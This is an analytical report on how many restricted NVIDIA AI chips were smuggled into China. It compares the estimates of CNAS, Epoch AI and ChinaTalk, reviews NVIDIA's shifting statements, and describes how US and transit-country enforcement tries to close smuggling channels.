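CNAS's 2025 report gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone. It considers two routes. In the first, shell companies bought small lots from resellers; the calculation with sellers and volumes covers this route. In the second, one to ten cloud companies acted as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. CNAS gave a 75% chance that only the first route was in large-scale use, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that its whole framework was wrong.

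CNAS probably gave the cloud route too little weight. That route dominates Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, though many of them took place in 2025, after the year CNAS was estimating. CNAS also warned that its estimate might be too high, because it had focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in the weeks between the Supermicro indictment and Epoch AI's study. It adds an estimate for 2025 to CNAS's figure for 2024. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria produced the 2025 estimate with a simulation similar to CNAS's. The table gives medians with 90% intervals. Where the original estimate gave only the number of chips or only H100e, the other figure comes from Epoch AI's conversions.

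| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| ChinaTalk, with CNAS for 2024 | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
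| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates differ less in number of chips than in H100e because the two groups assume different mixes of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI's median is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 54% higher in H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about half of that year's smuggled chips were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk's ratio of H100e to chips implies a Blackwell share of about 30%. Epoch AI's assumption is better supported, since the *Financial Times* described the B200 as the most widely available restricted chip in mid-2025 and both of the large diversion cases involve Blackwells.

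The 2024 estimate depends on how many of the chips were older A100s. CNAS assumed about a third and Epoch AI about a sixth. ChinaTalk did not adjust for A100s and counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's conversion would reduce that figure to 103,000 and ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

ChinaTalk's estimate also rose because of one news story, with no change in the actual flow of chips. News of the Supermicro indictment led Zakaria to raise the lower limit on smuggling, which increased the median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

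The three estimates rely partly on the same evidence. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024 unchanged, and the resale half of Epoch AI's model uses CNAS's ranges for sellers and volumes. CNAS took those ranges mainly from a few newspaper investigations in 2024. If CNAS overestimated how many chips a typical seller moves, all three estimates include that error.

### What the 2023 forecasts missed

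Some of the same people had forecast the trade before it grew. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected hundreds of restricted chips to reach China that year. For 2025, their central estimate was 5,500 chips, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. These forecasts assumed that Chinese buyers aimed for large quantities and that the United States took no new countermeasures. According to a later account by CNAS, a companion paper gave a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if there was a concerted smuggling effort.

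If Epoch AI's estimates are about right, these forecasts were far too low. Epoch AI's median for 2024 is over thirteen times the CNAS figure. Its median for 2025 is about fifty times Grunewald and Aird's and above the top of their interval. Epoch AI's medians are estimates too, so they can't prove the forecasts wrong. But the roughly 16,000 GPUs in the alleged Supermicro rush of spring 2025 are almost three times Grunewald and Aird's forecast for the entire year.

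The forecast got the routes right. Grunewald and Aird described shell companies placing small orders with distributors, and real cloud companies ordering in bulk and sending much of the hardware on to China. They expected the cloud companies to move about nine times as many chips in 2025, 14,000 compared with 1,500 for the shell companies.

They were also roughly right about the supply of chips. Their upper limit of 200,000 was about 4% of expected production, which implies that they expected about 5 million restricted chips to be made in 2025. NVIDIA says it had shipped 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, most of them that year, in addition to H100s and H200s. But they underestimated the share that smugglers could divert. They had lowered their figures because they thought large-scale smuggling would be harder in practice than it looked.

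The report's timing also played a part, because it appeared on 4 October 2023, two weeks before BIS announced that it would ban the legal substitutes, the A800 and H800. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before that month, but his industry sources said that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. A forecast that assumed the legal substitutes would disappear might have been much closer.

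### How much depends on two cases

With an accuracy of 80% and a detection rate of 25%, each H100e added to or removed from the known cases changes the total by 3.2 H100e. Megaspeed's 111,000 H100e therefore add either 355,000 H100e to the total or nothing, depending on whether the missing GPUs went to China. In November, Grunewald (2026) still wrote only that the company may have smuggled chips into China, in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 GPUs reflects that doubt, but no value in it is especially likely to be correct.

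The last row of the earlier table is the most sceptical reading of the two cases that still accepts the core of the Supermicro indictment. At a detection rate of 25%, it gives 188,000 H100e, which is below the lower end of Epoch AI's combined interval. This reading is probably too strict, because the $510 million covers only three weeks of a scheme that allegedly lasted well over a year.

Using one detection rate for every kind of scheme is also crude, since large schemes are more likely to be noticed. If half of large-scale diversion has been discovered but only a tenth of the small-scale trade, the large schemes would total about 260,000 H100e and the small ones 240,000, using the midpoints for Supermicro and Megaspeed and the same 20% discount. The combined 500,000 is close to Epoch AI's diversion estimate, but about half of the smuggled computing power would have come through small traders.

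Double counting within the list is a smaller risk. Three brokers on the list, who account for about 9,200 H100e, may have bought some of their chips from another listed scheme, but removing all of them would lower the known total by only 3%. An overlap between Supermicro and Megaspeed would inflate the total much more, but Megaspeed imported the missing GPUs in its own name, so the two counts probably cover different machines.

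Epoch AI also notes that the $1 billion of chips in the *Financial Times* investigation, about 44,000 H100e, may include servers from the Supermicro scheme. The possible overlap does not inflate the total, because Epoch AI averages the estimates from its two methods rather than adding them, but it makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Evidence since April 2026

Epoch AI has not revised its estimate. In late November, its *Geopolitics of AI* page still showed the study's original date, while other reports there were marked as updated. Epoch AI's data on chip ownership had left out smuggled chips, as *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains. Epoch AI added them on 30 April, the day after the study appeared, according to its *Changelog*.

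Several new cases have become public since then, including Earthmade's alleged $300 million of exports. Adding these to the 282,000 H100e and dividing by 25% again would overstate the total. The model already assumes that three-quarters of smuggled chips had escaped notice, and chips smuggled before 2026 that come to light now are among them. A new discovery raises the detection rate but barely changes the total, unless discoveries come much faster or slower than the model implies. Evidence about the old cases, such as Sun's guilty plea, affects the total more.

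The most useful new evidence comes from trade statistics, which do not depend on journalists or prosecutors finding a scheme. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, argues that smuggling would produce such a gap, because an exporter in Malaysia has to hide the destination, while an importer in China can declare the goods and pay the tax. C4ADS (2026) individually traced 50 shipments of restricted GPUs through three countries, but together they were worth less than half a percent of this $3.2 billion gap.

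The $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100e at the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case. Chinese buyers often pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so if importers declared what they had paid, the estimate would fall to between 90,000 and 120,000. Some of the gap may not be smuggling. Customs agencies often record imports by the country where the goods were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold lawfully through Singapore can appear in China's import figures but not in Malaysia's exports to China. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips. But if most of the gap is smuggled hardware, this one route accounts for between a third and three-fifths of Epoch AI's lower limit of 290,000, which makes totals far below that limit hard to defend.

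Some estimates are much higher. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reported in November that analysts had tracked more than 1.5 gigawatts of banned chips to China, or up to 1.5 million GPUs. The two numbers are roughly consistent, since an eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 10 kilowatts and 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.2 million such GPUs. The count may include most of 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate ends with 2025. Even so, 1.5 million GPUs would be more than three times Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips and well above its upper limit of 1.09 million. For both to be right, smugglers would have had to move about a million GPUs in 2026, a year of arrests and sharply rising prices in Shenzhen.

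## Smuggled chips compared with China's other sources of compute

Chinese companies obtain computing power for AI by buying smuggled chips, importing chips lawfully, buying chips from Chinese designers and renting capacity in data centres abroad. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated how much each of these four sources had provided up to then. The table uses ChinaTalk's figures except for smuggling, where Epoch AI's higher estimate replaces ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

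| Source | Volume in H100e | Main hardware | Legal risk | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling, through 2025 | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) | H100, H200, B200 | High for exporters and brokers abroad, low for buyers in China | Enforcement, price, no support from NVIDIA |
| Lawful imports, through 2025 | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | H20, H800, A100 | None if bought while legal | American licences, then Chinese import curbs |
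| Licensed H200s, 2026 | Tens of thousands on the mainland | H200 | Low if the buyer keeps to the licence | Beijing's import approvals |
| Domestic chips, to early 2026 | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | None for buyers in China | Supply of fast memory |
| Remote access, early 2026 | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | Up to the Blackwell generation | Low until November 2026; large suppliers now need a licence | The new American rule, limits on sending data abroad |

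### Lawful imports

The H20 makes up almost half of the lawful total. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them between 2024 and April 2025, for almost $18 billion according to Epoch AI. These chips come to about 220,000 H100e. The H800 adds 116,000 H100e, and the A100 and A800 together add another 100,000. ChinaTalk trusts this total more than its others because the sellers are public companies whose filings reveal a good deal about their Chinese sales. ChinaTalk is least sure about the A100, which NVIDIA sold all over the world.

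The 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate have three times the total arithmetic speed of the 1.5 million H20s, but less total memory speed. At 4 terabytes per second each, the H20s can together read about 6 million terabytes per second. The smuggled chips could read at most 3.7 million, and only if every one were a B200. Smuggled chips are therefore most valuable for training new models, while the lawful H20s may well do more of the work of running finished ones.

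Licensed H200s could have changed the balance between smuggled chips and other sources in 2026. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and James reports an allowance of up to 100,000 chips each, or up to a million in all. Beijing planned to admit far fewer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips, for training only. The same month, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

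Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more chips were sitting in Hong Kong. The location makes sense because the two governments' demands conflict. American conditions required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to limit their NVIDIA purchases to overseas operations, according to the newsletter AI Central. Hong Kong counts as China under US export rules but lies outside the mainland's customs border. It lacks the power to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

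The reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. According to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that NVIDIA had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, and in late August NVIDIA was still forecasting no data-centre revenue there. NVIDIA then reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter ending on 25 October, according to AsiaOne. At Epoch AI's average price of about $26,000, that would buy roughly 92,000 H200s, whereas 600,000 would cost over $15 billion. Either NVIDIA had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the stockpile is much smaller than reported.

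Few of the H200 chips seem to be getting into China. An eight-GPU H200 server cost over 6 million yuan (about $880,000) on the mainland at the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. Three people told Reuters that small quantities have entered through intermediaries. If such a chip ends up with the customer named in its American licence, whoever brought it in may have broken China's import rules but not America's export rules.

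Chinese companies are also turning to a new product they can buy lawfully. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined sticker price of over $35 billion. A card under the main American limit of 4,800 TPP is worth at most 0.3 H100e, so the whole order would add at most about 900,000 H100e. That could exceed all the compute smuggled through 2025. However, the cards may not all be delivered, and if they lack the dedicated links of NVIDIA's server GPUs, they will be much less useful for training large models than the total suggests.

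### Domestic chips and the shortage of memory

Huawei accounts for 78% of the domestic total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is a distant second with 70,500 H100e. The advertised speed of a 910C is about three-quarters that of an H100, or a third that of a B200. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always reach their advertised speed, and it calls the quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question. An H100e of Ascends may therefore be worth less to a developer than an H100e of smuggled NVIDIA chips, which run the software most AI developers already use.

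An AI chip needs a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. China can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could process 45,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions a year.

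HBM is much scarcer. In a forecast of China's 2026 chip acquisitions for the newsletter The Substrate, Erich Grunewald concludes that the shortage probably limits how many Ascend 910Cs and other Chinese AI chips can be assembled. Grunewald expects domestic production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as the Chinese memory maker CXMT produces more HBM. If so, smuggled chips are most valuable now, while Chinese factories can make processors faster than they can get memory for them.

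Domestic chips already dominate the open market. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that they would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026 and described the success of H200 shipments as highly uncertain. That share probably leaves out most smuggled chips, because market researchers base their figures on shipments from manufacturers and their suppliers.

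### Capacity rented abroad

Remote access is the largest of the four sources in ChinaTalk's count and the hardest to measure. Zakaria started with known data centres that Chinese companies have built or rented abroad. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Zakaria added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for rentals in America, Europe and elsewhere, then multiplied the total to allow for unreported rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

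King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, also in The Substrate, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI compute by over 60%. This is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for remote access, which is 56% of its total for chips inside China. The two estimates cover slightly different things, since many of the data centres ChinaTalk counts belong to companies outside the United States.

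Rented chips are often newer than anything a Chinese company can import lawfully, and NVIDIA will repair them. The distance between the data centre and engineers in China matters little for large training runs, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same facility. ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese developers probably can't use rented chips for such runs, because data takes too long to travel between China and the data centre. A reader disputed this under the article and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

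A smuggled Blackwell cluster has few advantages for a developer who can rent one in Malaysia. The main advantage is control, because a foreign government cannot order the owner to switch the cluster off. The November 2026 rule on remote access made that control more valuable.

### How a third of China's compute can be 3% of the world's

ChinaTalk's totals for lawful and domestic chips add up to 1.36 million H100e. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips would bring the compute on Chinese territory to about 2 million H100e, a third of it smuggled. The world's leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e in total, so the compute in China was about a tenth of the world's, and the smuggled chips were about 3%.

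The share also depends on whether the total includes rented capacity. The table combines four estimates of smuggling with ChinaTalk's figures for the other sources.

| Smuggled through 2025 (H100e) | Share of chips in China | Share including remote access | Share of the world's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 294,000 (Epoch AI, lower limit) | 18% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk, median) | 25% | 16% | 2% |
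| 663,000 (Epoch AI, median) | 33% | 22% | 3% |
| 1.59 million (Epoch AI, upper limit) | 54% | 40% | 8% |

As a rough check on China's total, the same reader pointed ChinaTalk to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a million billion operations per second.) If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual in Chinese statistics, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. That falls between ChinaTalk's total for lawful and domestic chips and its total with smuggled chips included. The official figure may not include hardware that its owners prefer to hide.

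ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand. Its analyst Nick Corvino estimated that China needs at least 558,000 H100e to train its models and serve their users. Corvino then assumed that Chinese companies use only 20% of their whole fleet at any time, which gives a total of 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's. The match is weak evidence about smuggling, because changing the assumption to 23% would give 2.4 million H100e, the total from the other three sources without any smuggled chips.

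### The forecast for 2026

The figures above are for chips China had accumulated by a certain date. Grunewald's forecast was that China would add 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be licensed H200s and 25% domestic Ascends. Smuggled chips would supply about 10%, or 20,000 B300-equivalents, with an interval of 2,000 to 100,000. The small remainder would be Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Huawei through proxies.

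(Twenty thousand is only 6% of 320,000. The percentages and the totals need not match exactly, because the median of a sum is usually different from the sum of the medians.)

At 2.5 H100e per B300, the forecast is roughly 50,000 H100e of smuggled chips, with an interval of 5,000 to 250,000. The central figure is only about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 for 2025, the year before.

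Most of the difference probably comes from the expected H200s. Sixty percent of the additions would be about 480,000 H200s, and a company that can buy an H200 with a warranty has less reason to pay extra for a smuggled chip. The gray market cooled in this way in July 2025, when Washington promised to allow the H20 again. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 also relies heavily on the Supermicro indictment of March 2026, so a forecast for 2026 made without it would have started from a smaller trade. The indictment led ChinaTalk to raise its median for 2025 by 30%.

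Smuggled chips can remain a large share of China's total compute even after they become a small share of what it adds each year. Suppose China began 2026 with 2 million H100e, a third of it smuggled, and then added 800,000, as Grunewald forecast, including 50,000 from smugglers. Smuggled chips would make up 6% of the year's additions but still about a quarter of the total at the end of the year, ignoring any that broke down. A report that smuggling had fallen to a few percent of new compute and another that a quarter of China's compute was smuggled could therefore both be correct.

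The H200 part of the forecast was clearly wrong, at least for the mainland, where some tens of thousands arrived instead of the expected 480,000. If the stockpile in Hong Kong is as large as reported, Grunewald was about right on how many H200s would be made for Chinese customers but wrongly expected Beijing to let them in.

This failure raises smuggling's share even if smugglers deliver no more than Grunewald expected. Without the H200s, only 40% of the forecast additions remain, and the share from smuggled chips rises from 10% to 25%. Demand probably shifted toward smuggled chips as well. Tom's Hardware reported that some companies were turning to the black market after Beijing's restrictions kept them from getting their H200s.

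Supply is less certain, because B300 prices could have risen from scarcer supply or higher demand. Particle.news' *China B300 AI Server Prices Hit $1 Million After Smuggling Crackdown* attributes the increase up to spring mainly to pressure on the gray market after the Supermicro charges. It also says many technology companies prefer to rent such servers, for up to 190,000 yuan a month, because they don't want restricted hardware on their books.

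Grunewald's median forecast of 50,000 H100e equals about 2,500 B300 servers. The channel Li Ling described to Caijing has a minimum order of 128 servers, so twenty minimum orders would reach that total. The *Financial Times* documented about 44,000 H100e in three months of 2025, and at that rate smugglers would pass the median before the middle of April. A total that small therefore requires a steep fall from 2025. The arrests and prices of 2026 make a fall plausible but do not show how steep it was. The forecast's upper limit of 250,000 H100e looks easier to defend than its median, because the main assumption that kept the median low turned out to be wrong.

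### NVIDIA's changing position

For a long time NVIDIA disputed that smuggling was happening. Fortune reported that when the AI company Anthropic called for tougher enforcement, NVIDIA accused it of telling "tall tales" about electronics hidden in fake baby bumps and shipped with live lobsters. The table lists later statements by NVIDIA and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Senator Elizabeth Warren collected three of them in a letter to the company, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. The statements of July and December 2025 come from Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a 'losing proposition'* (2025) and Alleyne's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'* (2025).

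| Date | Statement | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huang sees no evidence of AI chip diversion | The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 |
| July 2025 | NVIDIA calls data centres built from smuggled chips a "losing proposition" | The *Financial Times* had reported $1 billion of smuggled chips |
| 20 November 2025 | Huang again says there is no diversion | NVIDIA had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June, and prosecutors announced the Florida arrests the same day |
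| December 2025 | NVIDIA calls a report that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells "far-fetched" | The Justice Department had just announced Hsu's guilty plea |
| April 2026 | Huang says NVIDIA's market share in China has "dropped to zero" | Prosecutors had charged three people in the Supermicro case |
| October 2026 | NVIDIA calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" | Sun had pleaded guilty in the Supermicro case |
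| 3 December 2026 | Huang tells senators he believes smuggling is taking place | The US government had confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed |

By October, NVIDIA was arguing that smuggling was too small to matter, which Tom's Hardware paraphrased as a "non-factor". In December, Huang conceded that it exists, which NPR describes as a reversal and his first public acknowledgement that NVIDIA's chips had been smuggled into China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he also told senators that NVIDIA follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, which he called "very complicated".

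At the hearing, Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang did not accept that his earlier denials were false, saying, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

Huang's denial in May 2025 is much easier to defend than his denial in November. NPR reports that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, while The Straits Times reports that he first became aware in 2025 that the company might be diverting chips. Both can be true, and an investigation is not proof of diversion. But by November, Megaspeed had refused to let NVIDIA's staff inspect servers still in their boxes, and NVIDIA's general counsel had put the company on a no-ship list because of it. Huang could still argue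 that a refused inspection is grounds for suspicion rather than evidence, but investors and officials who heard the denial were unlikely to guess that NVIDIA had such suspicions about a major customer.

"Dropped to zero" can be true of NVIDIA's lawful sales while smuggled chips keep arriving. NVIDIA is also paid for diverted chips, but it records those sales under Malaysia or the United States. The investment firm Culper Research claims that China was behind more than 20% of NVIDIA's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, partly through smuggling and partly through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Culper had bet against NVIDIA's shares, so it had a reason to choose a high number. Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 is less than a tenth of the 3 million Blackwells that NVIDIA says it had shipped outside China by that October. Most of Culper's 20% would therefore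 have to come from chips that stayed abroad.

Smuggled chips make up too much of China's supply to be called "a drop in the bucket", unless Epoch AI and ChinaTalk have both overestimated smuggling several times over. Even Epoch AI's lower limit would make up almost a fifth of the chips in the country, and smuggled chips are among the best there. The phrase is a reasonable description of their share of NVIDIA's business or of the world's compute, of which they make up about 3%.

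Observers also disagree about whether those chips have made a difference to Chinese AI. Patrick reports in *Nvidia denies Latin America role in chip smuggling* that Anthropic alleged in spring 2026 that Chinese laboratories had relied partly on smuggled processors for their recent advances. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and has long campaigned for stricter controls. King, by contrast, thinks that the restrictions on chip sales appear to be working on the whole and that rented capacity is the larger gap. ChinaTalk counts the smuggled chips but is unsure how many can work together in large clusters without NVIDIA's support. American politicians rarely distinguish between the channels. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access together as ways of evading or violating the controls.

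Congress is now trying to find out what NVIDIA knew. Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and said in the company's defence that it had not known its chips were going to China. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to NVIDIA, which would show what the government told the company about Megaspeed and when.

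## How enforcement closes channels and how the trade responds

NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. The US government confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed 17 months later and has not charged it. A supplier can drop a customer on suspicion, without the evidence a prosecutor needs to convince a jury. But other sellers don't have to follow the supplier's ban, and five months after NVIDIA's, Megaspeed was importing NVIDIA's newest chips again.

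Companies and governments have at least seven ways to interrupt a smuggling channel. The evasions in the last column come mostly from cases that no court has yet decided.

| Interruption | Who decides | How soon it takes effect | How smugglers get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to sell | NVIDIA, a server maker or a distributor | Within days of the decision | They order through another company or another supplier |
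| Shipment hold | The seller's compliance staff, or customs officers | At once | Insiders get the hold lifted |
| End-use check | BIS or the supplier | Often months after delivery | They show the inspector replicas |
| Seizure | Customs officers or police where the goods are | At once, for one shipment | They send the next one by another route |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors, then a court | One to three years after the first shipment | Key people stay in countries that will not hand them over |
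| Transit permit | The trade ministry of the country on the route | From the day the rule starts | They describe the goods as something else |
| Chinese import control | China's customs and regulators | At once | Intermediaries bring in small lots |

### Refusals by suppliers

A refusal can stop a sale quickly. The failed Thai order ran into the manufacturer's checks within four months and no server left the seller, while the criminal charges took another two years.

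A block on sales to a whole region is harder to get round than a block on a single customer. Days after the American rule of 19 November 2026, NVIDIA blocked shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). The company and its partners were still working out how to comply. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that NVIDIA told local partners the suspension was temporary, and predicts that the region's data-centre industry will slow down. Much of the harm therefore falls on operators that follow the rules.

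Until BIS grants the first licences, the rule's licence requirement works as a ban for every buyer that is not exempt, although Morrison Foerster notes that some shipments already on their way get 30 days' grace. BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025. At that pace, a company that applied on the day the rule took effect would get a decision in late January.

The better a supplier knows its customers, the better it can target its refusals. In *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, Dent (2026) reported on 2 October that US officials had highlighted gaps in NVIDIA's due diligence. Such gaps can be large. In the Megaspeed affair, NVIDIA undercounted Megaspeed's purchases through hardware partners by 50,000 chips. In a letter to the Commerce Department that the Senate Banking Committee published, senators argued that NVIDIA cannot outsource its duty to check. They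 quoted BIS guidance against "self-blinding", or taking steps to avoid bad information, which counts against a company in a penalty case.

*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, a Fortune commentary (Caro, 2026), argues that NVIDIA grew rich without knowing where its chips went. NVIDIA rejects this view of its controls. In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), its spokesperson said that the company's due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". The Thai order supports the claim about due diligence, but the Supermicro case is hard to reconcile with the claim about enforcement.

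### What BIS can inspect and punish

BIS is a small agency, with 585 positions in fiscal year 2024, 247 of them in export enforcement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). CNAS put the agency's mid-2025 budget at $191 million. Gerut reports that Congress has since added $44 million, along with export control officers for Taiwan and Finland. The administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, and Torres Trade Law says the plan includes 290 more enforcement agents.

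Meanwhile, BIS has lost experienced staff. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* puts turnover at nearly 20%, a figure that counts departures but not replacements. BIS says it has greatly increased its enforcement personnel in 2026, so it may now have more agents but fewer experienced licensing officers. The new licence requirement for five countries gives those officers more work.

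The enforcement arm received $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. In three weeks of that year, the Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted servers worth almost six times that amount. CNAS made a similar comparison for 2024, estimating that smugglers had earned about $140 million in profit from three reported cases.

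BIS physically inspects few exports. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, or about 25 per country, across every kind of controlled product. All but 54 took place after delivery. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that officers verify less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG, 2026). Officers choose from declared exports, so they cannot select a server that entered China under false papers. A separate Commerce OIG audit of the controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 found weaknesses in how BIS picks high-risk shipments and follows up violations, though BIS may have improved since.

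BIS's penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. But a single settlement with Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. The largest penalty of 2026 so far, $252 million, was against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Both are established companies with assets to lose, unlike most of the exporters and brokers in the chip cases.

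BIS also lists 705 detentions of goods, 232 seizures and 455 warning letters for fiscal 2025, but does not say how many involved AI chips. Its agents have many other duties. The first convictions in the report's appendix concern Russian money laundering, drones for drug smugglers in Mexico, firearms and stolen vehicles.

David Peters, who heads the enforcement arm, says the maximum fines are too low "to punish and deter bad actors". The limit is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the first Thai order, it would have been about $340 million. A small trading company could not pay that, and a broker in Hong Kong can ignore it, so a higher limit would mainly deter the large suppliers that sell to them.

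BIS can also act without catching anyone, by adding a company to the Entity List. This warns every supplier at once that it needs a licence to sell to that company. In July 2026 Senator Warren complained, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that BIS had added nobody since 9 October 2025. She cited a Reuters report that BIS had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. BIS points to 142 additions in 2025, which is consistent with Warren's account if they all came by 9 October.

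Some Commerce Department investigators reportedly lost confidence in their own department. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source who said that cases "died inside Commerce", after which investigators turned to the FBI. The accusation comes from unnamed insiders. The commerce secretary is due to testify about NVIDIA on 17 December. Another sign that decisions have moved outside the department is that its Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

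### What transit countries have changed

Malaysia has gone furthest in writing its own rules. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin, and told companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule gave Malaysian customs legal grounds to stop a server without having to enforce American law.

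The permit rule did not stop every machine. In late 2025, months after the rule began, Gigabyte shipped a Malaysian customer the GB300 rack that was later found in Shanghai. If the rack reached that customer, it then left Malaysia either without a permit or with one obtained by deception. The rule works only when exporters declare the goods or officers inspect the crates.

Malaysian police opened an investigation under the Strategic Trade Act in April 2025, before the permit rule, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). It covers whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub. The trade ministry now leads an inquiry that includes customs, the central bank and the tax authority. Nineteen months after the police investigation began, the home minister declined to say whether investigators had found evidence to support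 the allegations.

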